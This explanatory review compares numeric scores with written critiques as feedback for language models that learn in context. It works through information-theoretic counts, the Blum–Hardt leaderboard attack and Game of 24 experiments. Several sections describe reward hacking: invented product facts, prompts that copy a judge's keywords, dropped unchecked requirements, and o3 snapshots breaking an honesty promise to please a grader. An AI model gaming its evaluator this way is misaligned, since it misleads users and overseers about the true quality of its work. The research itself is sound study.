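# Numeric scores versus written critiques as feedback for language models that learn in context

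## Language models that learn from feedback in their prompt

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. Users can rarely change the weights, but they can put anything they like in the prompt, including the model's earlier attempts at a task and feedback on those attempts. On many tasks, the next attempt is then better. The feedback may be just a number, such as 4 out of 10, or a few sentences about what went wrong. Researchers have tried both and disagree about which works better.

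The procedure is a loop. The model receives a task and writes an attempt. An evaluator, which can be a program, a set of tests, a person or another language model, issues feedback on it. The next prompt contains the task again together with the attempt and the feedback, and the model tries once more. One attempt and the feedback on it make a round, and the prompt grows with every round. In symbols,

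$$y_{t+1} \sim M(x, y_0, f_0, y_1, f_1, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the attempt in round $t$, $f_t$ the feedback on it, and $M$ the model. $M$ carries no index for the round because its weights stay the same throughout. If the sixth attempt is better than the first, the longer prompt must be responsible, or else luck, since a model that samples its words writes something different each time. A model in this position is an in-context learner: its weights are fixed, and its answers change because earlier attempts and feedback are in its prompt.

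When the feedback consists of rewards, the process is called in-context reinforcement learning, after the training methods that shift an agent's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher numerical reward. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) uses something close to the simplest version. The prompt contains as many past answers as fit, each with its score after the word "Reward", and an instruction either to write something unlike all the previous answers or to write the best answer possible based on the highest-scoring ones. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a process in which the model also has to reflect in writing, after a low reward, on how it could do better. So two papers on "in-context reinforcement learning" may differ in whether the model learns from scores alone or also from written reflections.

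A model retains what it learns from feedback in its prompt only while that feedback remains there. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), distinguishes feedback that acts while a model is answering from feedback that developers use to update its weights. A remark such as "step 3 has an error" can change the answer in progress, but it won't affect the model's next task unless someone stores it and puts it in the prompt again.

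### One attempt with a score, then with a critique

Suppose an online shop wants a short description of a camping lantern, and the only information about it in the prompt is its name. The model writes, "Light up your nights with the TrailGlow! You will love its modern look and outstanding quality, wherever your next adventure takes you." The evaluator gives this description 4 out of 10.

The learner can conclude from that score that the text is mediocre, but very little else. The problem might be the slogan, the length, the missing facts or the exclamation mark. So it changes something and gets another score. If a longer version also scores 4, length probably does not matter, and if a version that mentions the lantern's weight scores 6, facts probably do. The learner can find out what matters only by comparing the scores of different attempts, so it needs several, and if it changes two things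 at once it cannot tell which one affected the score.

Suppose the evaluator returns the same score of 4 with two sentences: "The description contains no concrete facts, such as how long the battery lasts. The opening line is a slogan that could sell anything." The learner can drop the slogan in the next round, but its prompt doesn't give the battery life. If it invents a figure, such as "40 hours on a single charge", it has followed the critique, and its score will go up if the evaluator never compares the text with the specification sheet.

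### Four grades of feedback

Feedback can be more or less detailed, and four grades cover most of what experimenters use:

- A verdict: pass or fail, right or wrong.
- A score: one number on a scale, like the lantern's 4 out of 10.
- A score for each part or criterion: facts 1, style 5, grammar 9.
- A critique: ordinary language that says what is wrong with an attempt, and sometimes how to fix it.

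A verdict is a score with two possible values, so verdicts and scores are both scalar (single-number) rewards. Evaluators often combine scores with written feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model judge college application essays on grammar and punctuation, depth, details and style, each from 1 to 10, then give an overall mark and written suggestions. Such an experiment cannot show on its own whether the marks or the suggestions produced the results.

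Critiques also differ in what they tell the learner. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Supplying 35 corrects this sum, while the remark about carrying might also help with the next one. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for solutions with several steps, in which the evaluator might name the first wrong step, correct that step, or give the whole solution. When the evaluator gives the whole solution, hardly anything is left to learn, and a model that seems to learn fast may only be copying.

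The usual argument for written feedback over numeric scores is that a number conveys too little information. In *LLF-Bench*, a set of practice environments for learning from language feedback, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward reduces everything the teacher wants to convey to one value, and that the learner has to find out what the task is for while still learning how to do it. But feedback in words can be just as limited, since "You've received a reward of 4" conveys no more than the number 4.

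### Evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback

How much a written comment adds to a score depends on the type of comment. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts teachers' comments into three types, which it takes from education research and matches to existing machine learning methods. Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner did ("Good job"), and the paper treats it as equivalent to a scalar value. Imperative feedback names the correct action, or one to avoid ("You should have gone to the living room"). Descriptive feedback, the most varied type, gives explicit information about how the learner should change its behaviour, including explanations and strategies ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"). In the lantern example, the three types would be "weak copy", "you should have opened with the battery life" and "people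 who buy camping gear want numbers".

Their formal treatment makes it clear why the type matters. They assume that a teacher has a hidden set of preferences $w$, one weight for each feature of the situation, and that the reward for an action is the sum of the weights of its features:

$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\phi$ lists which features are present. The learner has to infer $w$. After "Good job", it can only raise its estimate for every feature involved in its last run, whether or not that feature deserved it. A descriptive remark is about particular features, so it gives direct evidence of the evaluator's criteria. The scheme of Sumers and colleagues reconstructs those criteria from what the evaluator says.

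They also studied what kinds of feedback people give when they are free to choose. In 104 pairs, one person steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, while the other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages between rounds. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise or blame as their partners improved. Commands may have been rare partly because, in this game, spelling out the best route was harder than saying which shapes were valuable.

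### Critiques from the learner and critiques from outside

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for learning from written feedback in context. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), uses a single model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with all earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt. The instructions encourage comments that identify a specific phrase and propose a specific change.

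In *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), a language model receives an evaluator's signal, often just success or failure, and writes a reflection on what it should have done differently. The reflection goes into a small memory, usually one to three entries, that is included in the prompt for the model's next try.

In both systems, the learner writes its own critique. This can help because, on a second look, the model may use information it had but did not use the first time. Madaan and colleagues report gains of about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. But the critique comes from the same weights and prompt as the attempt, so it cannot add information about the evaluator. In Reflexion, the only outside information may be a single pass or fail. An external critique comes from an evaluator with information that the learner lacks, such as an answer key, a hidden rubric, compiler output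 or a customer's taste.

A comparison of scores with critiques has to separate feedback the model generates itself from feedback that contains outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily the two get mixed. Several earlier studies had reported that models improve when they review their own reasoning, but some of them used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This effectively checked the model's answer in every round and kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on a set of school maths problems. When the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and on common-sense questions it dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. Madaan and colleagues found the same limit. On maths problems, ChatGPT's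 comment on its own work was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gains were much larger if an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

The instructions that researchers write for the critic can also add information. In one task, Self-Refine asks for a sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts, and it reports that revision raised the share covered from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the critic's prompt described the task more fully than the writer's prompt did, and this difference explained most of the apparent benefit of the critique. When they gave the writer the fuller description at the start, its first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

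A third trap is that feedback loops get extra tries. A loop that produces nine answers has nine chances to get one right, so it should be compared with nine answers produced without feedback. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for a method in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. The method scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. All these tests used models from 2023, and newer ones may well be better judges of their own reasoning, but testing them requires the same comparison.

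It is less clear whether a second model counts as an outside source. Huang and colleagues class feedback from other models as external. That seems too broad when the question is what feedback reveals, because a copy of the learner with the same prompt has no new information to offer. Tayal and colleagues make the related point that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. They add that even accurate outside feedback can fail to help, because a model may read a correct error message and blame the wrong line of code. A learner can also score its own work, and that score is no more external than a comment it writes for itself.

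### Speed, exposure and reward hacking

The score measures what the evaluator checks. True quality is how well the text serves the purpose that the evaluator was meant to measure. For the lantern text with its invented 40-hour battery, that purpose is to inform customers and sell lanterns without misleading anyone. A blind spot is an aspect of true quality that the evaluator fails to check or judges wrongly, such as whether the stated facts are true. Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score while true quality stays the same or falls.

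Papers define "reward hacking" slightly differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploits of the reward or the measurement itself, and distinguishes it from "specification gaming", the broader habit of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point. McKee-Reid and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Researchers first observed reward hacking in training, where the weights change to fit the reward. Pan and colleagues argue that a feedback loop in the prompt is enough to cause it, because the loop also optimises against an imperfect proxy for what people want. They measure it as the gap between the evaluator's scores and those of human graders who use the same rubric. Reward hacking does not require bad intent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites work on finite evaluations that explains, without assuming a malicious agent,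 why whatever the evaluator leaves out is neglected. Because the learner's own score may be unreliable, detecting reward hacking takes a held-out check, an evaluation whose results the learner never sees.

One way numeric scores and critiques can differ is in speed, meaning how many rounds a learner needs to reach a given true quality. Cheng and colleagues expect critiques to remove much of the trial and error, and Xu and colleagues prove that the reduction is exponential in certain idealised problems. But Song and colleagues argue that when a model revises its work using its own critiques, invented faults accumulate over rounds, whereas a score leaves the model to find the pattern in its past attempts. This objection has much less force against critiques from outside the model, such as a compiler's error message or an expert's remark.

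The other is exposure, or whether richer feedback tells the learner more about the evaluator's criteria and blind spots, so that it finds shortcuts sooner. The lantern critique revealed that the evaluator wants figures, and a learner that sees repeated comments on figures but none on their accuracy has some reason to conclude that nobody checks them. A learner with only scores could also make up a number, see its score rise from 4 to 7, and keep the number. Critiques are not necessary for cheating, since the models that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested found ways to game their tasks with only a reward and their own reflections.

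## How much a score and a critique can reveal about the evaluator

A critique seems to reveal more about an evaluator than a score does, and we can count how much more in a small artificial case.

### A hidden checklist

Suppose an evaluator grades product descriptions against a secret checklist of eight features. The eight come from a list of 64 that a description can include, such as the battery life, the weight, the price or a warning about rain. The learner is given the full list and told that eight features count, but not which eight. In each round it submits a description with any combination of features and receives feedback. How many rounds does it need to identify the checklist?

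There are

$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368 \approx 2^{32.04}$$

possible checklists. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and it then halves the number of possibilities, so singling out one checklist takes about 32 bits. Feedback that can take $m$ different values carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits per round, and this sets a floor under the number of rounds.

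A pass/fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. With 32 verdicts the learner can distinguish at most $2^{32}$, or 4.29 billion, checklists. This is slightly fewer than the number possible, so the learner needs at least 33 verdicts to be sure of identifying the right one. A score that counts how many of the evaluator's eight features are present has nine possible values, from 0 to 8, and carries at most 3.17 bits. Ten scores can distinguish at most 3.49 billion checklists, so the learner needs at least 11.

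In practice the learner will need more, because feedback rarely carries the maximum information. If a description contains a random half of the 64 features, its score will be 3, 4 or 5 about three times in four, and will carry 2.46 bits on average. A pass/fail verdict on the same description carries almost no information, because the learner can predict that it will fail. It passes only if all eight checked features are among its 32, and the chance of that is about 1 in 420. The verdict would carry a full bit only if the description had an even chance of passing, which would require it to include 59 of the 64 features.

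Still, a systematic learner can get fairly close to the floor. With scores, it can submit half of the features, subtract to find how many checked features are in the other half, and keep splitting every block that contains a checked feature until it reaches single features. This takes at most 31 rounds. With verdicts, it can put the features in a fixed order and search for the shortest run from the start that passes. The last feature in that run must be on the checklist. Finding it takes at most six rounds, so finding all eight takes at most 48.

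Now suppose the evaluator writes a critique that names one missing feature. The learner starts with a description that has none of the 64 features and adds each one as the evaluator names it. Eight critiques complete the list. Seven are not enough if the evaluator can choose which missing feature to name, because the eighth could be any of the remaining 57. If the critique names every missing feature, one round is enough.

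| Feedback | Possible answers | Most bits per round | Rounds needed at least | Rounds that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 33 | 48 |
| Score from 0 to 8 | 9 | 3.17 | 11 | 31 |
| Critique naming one missing feature | 65 | 6.02 | 8 | 8 |
| Critique naming all missing features | 4.4 billion | 32.04 | 1 | 1 |

The complete critique also reveals that the other 56 features are unchecked, provided the learner knows that the evaluator mentions everything it finds missing. The learner can then drop all 56 and keep full marks, even if one of them is the warning that the lantern is not waterproof. A learner with scores ends up with the same knowledge, since it knows that eight features are checked and eventually finds all eight, but it needs between 11 and 31 rounds instead of one.

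Outside this example, a learner doesn't get a list of candidates, but a language model has been trained on many rubrics and can guess what an evaluator of product descriptions is likely to want. If it could narrow the 64 candidates down to 16, only 12,870 checklists would remain, and the minimum would fall to 14 verdicts or 5 scores. The counts for bare scores may therefore overstate how much feedback a well-informed learner needs.

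### Bare scores leak too

Machine learning competitions show how much a patient contestant can learn from scores alone. On Kaggle, which hosts them, contestants submit predictions for a test set whose labels the organisers withhold. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on one part of the test set, and the organisers use the other part for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets a contestant climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data.

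Take a test with 10,000 yes/no labels and a contestant who may submit 1,000 answer sheets:

1. Fill in all 1,000 sheets at random and submit them.
2. Keep every sheet that scores at least half, and reverse every answer on the others. A sheet that was 49.6% right is now 50.4% right.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets give.

The final sheet gets about 60% of the scored labels right but 50% on new data, because the contestant has learnt about these particular labels and nothing about the task.

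The 60% can be derived in a few lines. With $n$ labels, the score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and its average distance from one half is $\delta = 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, or 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 labels. After the reversals, every sheet is better than chance by $\delta$ on average. So on any one question, $k$ sheets cast about $k\delta$ more votes for the right answer than half of $k$, while the vote count varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/2$. The advantage in standard deviations is

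$$\frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{k}/2} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}$$

For $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is 0.25, and a normally distributed vote count is then on the right side of one half about 60% of the time. As long as the advantage is small, the accuracy is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

and the gain grows with the square root of the number of queries divided by the number of labels. With four times as many sheets, the gain nearly doubles, to about 69% accuracy.

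In the version that Blum and Hardt analyse, the contestant discards the bad sheets instead of reversing them, which wastes half of the queries, but the gain still grows at the same rate. They prove that, with probability 2/3, the gain is at least proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The attack still works when scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimals gives no protection. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard, the attacker's leaderboard results became strongly biased while its error on the other 8,000 stayed close to one half.

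But contestants may not exploit a leak even when they can. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest this is because a contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission clearly beats the last one learns much less from it than the attacker does. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the safer course of judging contestants only on held-out examples, whose accuracy the leaderboard has never reported.

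For an in-context learner, what matters is $k/n$, the ratio of rounds to labels or checks. A model that gets ten rounds against 10,000 labels would gain about one percentage point from this attack. With only 100 yes/no checks, ten rounds would again raise its score to about 60%. Evaluators in prompt loops often check a few dozen things or fewer, so even a short conversation can reveal much of what they check.

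### Learning from language feedback in theory

Xu and colleagues set out to measure how much a given kind of feedback helps a learner. In their setting, the learner picks an action in each round, such as a whole answer to a problem, and the environment responds with feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The goal is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost compared with taking the best action every time.

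Behind the environment is a true hypothesis, a text that fully describes the problem and fixes both the reward and the feedback for every action. In the checklist example, a hypothesis would be one of the 4.4 billion checklists. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and three assumptions make learning possible:

- The learner can work out from any hypothesis what reward an action would earn if that hypothesis were true.
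- It has a "hypothesis verifier", a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that is 0 if feedback $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$, and positive if it is not.
- The feedback is unbiased, so that, on average over the feedback that a hypothesis would generate, no other hypothesis fits better than that one.

Their complexity measure is the *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which each new action could still surprise the learner. More exactly, write $m(\eta, \eta', a)$ for the misfit between $\eta$ and the feedback that $\eta'$ would generate on action $a$: the average value of $\ell$ for $\eta$, minus the lowest average that any hypothesis achieves. An action $a$ depends on earlier actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ if any two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ that the verifier can hardly tell apart on those actions,

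$$m(\eta, \eta', a_1) + \cdots + m(\eta, \eta', a_n) \le \epsilon^2,$$

also agree to within $\epsilon$ on the reward of $a$. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on its predecessors in this way. The more each piece of feedback settles, the shorter the sequence.

The dimension can be calculated for different kinds of feedback on a solution with several steps. Suppose there are $L$ steps, a set $S$ of possible moves at each step, and a reward of 1 only if every step is right. If the feedback is just the reward, the dimension is of order $|S|^L$, because the learner may have to try every sequence. If the feedback gives the position of the first wrong step, the dimension falls to $|S|L$. If it also corrects that step, the dimension is $L$, and if it gives the whole solution, the dimension is a constant. With ten possible moves and six steps, and ignoring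 constant factors, the four dimensions are a million, 60, 6 and 1.

In a second example, the learner has to find a string of $L$ zeros and ones. If it is rewarded only for the fully correct string, it may need $2^L$ attempts. If it gets written feedback on whether each digit is right, the dimension is 1.

Both examples compare language with a verdict, and a graded score would do much better than a verdict. If the score is the number of correct digits, the learner can change one digit at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. For a string of 32 digits, 32 scores are enough, compared with up to 4.3 billion verdicts. Verdicts do so badly here because a string can't contain both a zero and a one in the same place. A product description can contain all 64 features at once, so 48 verdicts were enough for the learner with the checklist. The exponential advantage of language therefore depends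 on how little the alternative reveals.

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from rewards, provided that hypotheses with different rewards also differ in how well they fit the feedback. Random text fails this condition, and the dimension is then infinite. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps all hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If these share a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. Over $T$ rounds, its regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the hypothesis set. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

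The language-model version of HELiX has the model sample several lines of thought as hypotheses and score each candidate action under each one. In Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this earned more reward than a plain prompt that asks for one line of reasoning and one action per round. The counts above are limits on what a learner could find out, and this result suggests that a model that simply reads its feedback and answers may use much less.

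The theory does not directly cover an evaluator's blind spots, because it assumes that the feedback comes from the same hypothesis that determines the reward. But if the learner's idea of the reward is off by $\delta$, the bound on its regret grows by a term proportional to $\delta T$, which does not average out over time, however informative the feedback is. Similarly, if an evaluator overlooks something, better critiques would lead the learner to the evaluator's preferred answer sooner but would not correct what the evaluator overlooks.

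### Does richer feedback lead to shortcuts sooner?

The worry that critiques speed up reward hacking rests on four premises:

1. A critique identifies the evaluator's criteria in fewer rounds than a score does.
2. The evaluator's criteria differ from true quality.
3. Meeting the criteria alone is cheaper than producing true quality.
4. The learner pursues the evaluator's approval.

If all four hold, a learner with critiques should find shortcuts earlier than one with scores.

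A critique can reveal more about an evaluator than a score can. The checklist count supports this, and Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes the same case with a baker whose cake is marked only "4/5". In the checklist example, however, the critique and the score come from the same list. A language model acting as judge may score by different criteria from those in its critique. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions to match expert labels on 54 code repositories, and it reports that the judge may reweight or ignore the text of its rubric. A learner that reads such a judge's critiques learns the stated criteria, but it may still need scores to find the ones the judge applies.

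Critiques also depend on who writes them. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to legal questions and received identical requests for constructive feedback. Their feedback differed systematically, and DeepSeek-V3's stricter comments led to prompts overfitted to particular cases. So a critique can reveal much more about one judge's habits than about what makes a good legal answer.

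There is nearly always some gap between an evaluator's judgment and true quality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the wording of rubrics, which define what to evaluate but often not how, so a text can satisfy a criterion literally but miss its meaning. For instance, a rubric that asks for completeness may reward long answers with little content.

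*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a real case much like the hidden checklist. A model learned to generate scientific abstracts, and a checker looked for eight items, such as the research area, the organism and the sample size. One output was a single very short sentence that mentioned all eight and scored 8 out of 8, although it lacked the length and detail of a real abstract. This happened in training, where the weights change, but the flaw was in the checker and would also affect an in-context learner.

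Researchers usually estimate the size of the gap with a second evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. One measure is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so this gives only an estimate.

A learner cannot always exploit a wrong score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of an evaluator that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The ranking of the answers is still right, so a learner that optimizes for the score ends up with the best answer. The risk depends on whether the evaluator makes its mistakes on answers that the learner can produce and would come to prefer.

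Wahi also reports a case from a deployed system in which a program rewrote a prompt to score better with a judge. The new prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes what looks like the same incident and explains that copying phrases was an easier way to raise the score than becoming more precise.

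The checklist example implies a stronger claim, that a learner will drop whatever nobody checks. Han and Kim (2026) ran the best test of this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixing their hypotheses in advance. They ran three programs that rewrite prompts to raise a score. The original question-answering prompt required the model to output a single JSON object (a structured data format) and nothing else, cite only paragraphs that appear in the source text, admit when a question has no answer, and keep the answer to 20 words. The programs received a score for correct answers only.

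On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, and the share of outputs with invalid citations rose by 11 to 42 percentage points. Most of the damage came from the 200-token limit on responses, although it looked like the damage that had been predicted. The new prompts made the model write out its reasoning before its answer, and many responses hit the limit before the answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the citations, admissions of ignorance and short answers were about as good as with the old prompts, or slightly better.

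The requirement to output only JSON did suffer. Between 26% and 62% of the outputs now began with a passage of reasoning, compared with 3% under the original prompt, although the instruction was still there. Outputs from the original prompt had often broken this rule too, but mostly with formatting marks that a program can strip. It seems that the outputs still met requirements that didn't lower the score, and broke the JSON rule because it conflicted with getting the answer right. Han and Kim did not test the effect of the reasoning separately, and their programs tried at most ten different prompts per run, so a longer search might do more harm. Still, the premise seems to need narrowing to say that a learner gives up an unchecked feature when keeping it lowers the score.

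*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models behave differently depending on what they believe their grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. They did this with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

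This is strong evidence that training can make a model sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't directly apply to feedback in a prompt. The models had no safety training, and the researchers deliberately changed the models' beliefs through their weights. The researchers feared that a model would disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or treat it as a test, and some of their transcripts show models treating it as a test. In *COBALT* (2026), which did put feedback in the prompt, recent models revised their code to fit incorrect test results, although they could not alter the tests.

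The model may not need to pursue anything. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs and discarding the others will collect the evaluator's mistakes, whether or not any part of the system represents them. If the prompt tells the model to build on its best-scoring attempts, the loop itself satisfies the fourth premise.

### Three objections

Unlike a score, a critique can convey the purpose of a task as well as what the evaluator checks. For example, an evaluator that only checks a product description for battery life might write, "A buyer cannot tell whether this lantern will last a night." A learner that infers from this that the description should help buyers might also give the charging time and brightness settings.

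There is some evidence that explaining what counts can make a model behave better. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model played a game that it could win only by committing to the right location with the right token. It stopped with a false verdict in 18 of 59 games. After the experimenters added one sentence explaining how to win, it did so in 0 of 58 games, and its attempts at a proper commitment rose from 4 of 59 games to 42 of 58. The experiment tested only one system, and the disclosed criterion was the game's actual goal, so the model could not exploit a difference between the two. The result shows that disclosure can help when the evaluator measures the right thing.

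Han and Kim's study contains a similar case. In a second set of runs, any output that broke a requirement scored zero, and a written remark available to the optimisers identified the requirement. Two of the three optimisers pass these remarks on to the model that rewrites the prompt. With these two, the share of outputs in strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74% and from 64% to 78%, while the share of correct answers fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. The third optimiser, which does not pass the remarks on, returned the original prompt every time. Nearly all of its starting outputs scored zero, so the scores gave it little information. The optimisers differ in other ways too, so the written remarks may not be the whole explanation. Here the richer feedback helped the learner meet a requirement it would otherwise have broken, because the experimenters had included that requirement in the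 evaluation.

Another objection is that a learner usually can't tell whether a critique is complete. A judge may stop after three remarks because three seemed enough. If the learner knows that the checklist has eight items and the critique has named three, almost 6 million checklists remain possible, and the learner can't yet tell whether a feature the critique left out is on the checklist. This weakens the argument that critiques expose blind spots, but in the checklist example it only delays the learner by a round at a time. The learner can submit a description with only the named features, and if the evaluator still finds something missing, the list was incomplete. If the evaluator awards 8 out of 8, the other 56 features don't count. With real texts the test is less conclusive, because features overlap and judges are inconsistent. It also requires a learner willing to risk a bad score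 to find out what it can leave out.

Finally, a learner that searches using only scores can find the same shortcuts. The leaderboard attack needs no description of the test, and in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* the optimiser found the judge's bias towards certain keywords although nothing in the search history had pointed to it. How much a critique adds then depends on how often the shortcut appears by accident. If one attempt in ten contains it, a learner has a 65% chance of finding it in ten independent attempts, and a score is enough for the learner to keep it. If only one attempt in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1%, whereas a learner whose critique names the feature can include it in the next attempt.

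## Learning from scores alone: Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld

The main experimental evidence for using scores alone comes from Song and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They showed language models their own past attempts with numeric scores, and on most tasks these models did better than models that wrote comments on their own work. If that held for critiques in general, an evaluator could drop its written feedback without slowing the learner down. But this comparison covers only comments that models wrote on their own work, and a later set of experiments casts doubt on whether the scores caused the improvement.

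### The loop and its instructions

In Song and colleagues' version of the feedback loop, the prompt contains only the task, the scored past attempts and a fixed instruction.

Other systems add components to this kind of loop, such as summaries of past attempts or a rule that keeps only the best attempts. Song and colleagues left these out so that any improvement would come from the scores.

A learner working by trial and error has to try new ideas to find better ones, but it also has to use what it has already found. The method therefore has an exploration instruction, to produce something new, and an exploitation instruction, to get a higher reward. In one version, the program alternates between the two. In the other, the prompt contains both and the model picks one.

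The scores can come from the rules of an environment, from a separate model trained to give them, or from the learner itself under a different prompt. Song and colleagues expect even the learner's own scores to help, because they assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but they expect the best achievable performance to be lower than with outside scores. In two of their three main tasks, GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and scored them.

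### Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. GPT-4.1 worked on 100 puzzles. Each attempt had three steps that each combined two of the remaining numbers, followed by the complete expression. After every step, GPT-4.1 also judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, giving 3 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible".

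In one attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model added 9 and 10 to get 19, which earned 3 points. It then subtracted 13 to get 6, which earned another 3, and added the remaining 4 to get 10, which earned 0. All three ratings are correct, because 4 × 6 = 24 was still available before the last step. From these scores, a learner can see that it only needs to change the final operation.

Step ratings reveal far more than a verdict on the whole answer would. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results, so there are up to 36 possible first steps, then 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences. If only one sequence worked, a learner given only pass/fail verdicts might have to try every one. With accurate step ratings, each failed attempt would rule out one particular move. There are at most 35 + 17 + 5 = 57 wrong moves to rule out, so the learner would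 succeed by its 58th attempt. Real puzzles often have several solutions, and GPT-4.1 does not always rate steps correctly, but the step ratings still give much of the information that a remark such as "the last step is wrong" would.

After 50 rounds, the learner with alternating instructions had solved 90% of the puzzles, and the one that chose its own instruction had solved 84%. The competing methods solved about half:

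- Self-Refine, in which the model comments on its own draft and revises it, solved 47%.
- Reflexion, in which the model reads the score and writes a reflection for its next try, solved 44%.
- Independent attempts without any feedback ("best of N") solved 49%.

A single attempt solved 6%, and a single attempt with a long passage of trial and error before the answer solved 47%.

The figures for the looping methods are the share of puzzles solved in at least one attempt so far. A program checked the answers exactly, and the learners never saw its results. The independent attempts had an advantage, because Song and colleagues used this checker to pick the best one. Even so, 50 independent attempts solved only 49% of the puzzles, which suggests that GPT-4.1 kept making the same mistakes when it started from scratch.

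### Creative writing and ScienceWorld

For the creative writing task, the model received four unrelated sentences and had to write a coherent story of four short paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. GPT-4.1 compared each text with a fixed paragraph about a sunrise and scored its coherence from 1 to 10, where 5 meant equally coherent. The model received one score per attempt.

Song and colleagues compared the methods using Alpaca-Eval, in which a language model picks the better of two texts, with a correction for length. The text that the learner with scores wrote in round 50 won 86% of its comparisons against Self-Refine, 94% against the best of 50 independent attempts, 78% against a single attempt with long reasoning and 59% against Reflexion. Over another 50 rounds, the coherence score of their method kept rising, while Self-Refine's score levelled off and then declined, probably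 because its prompt had grown very long.

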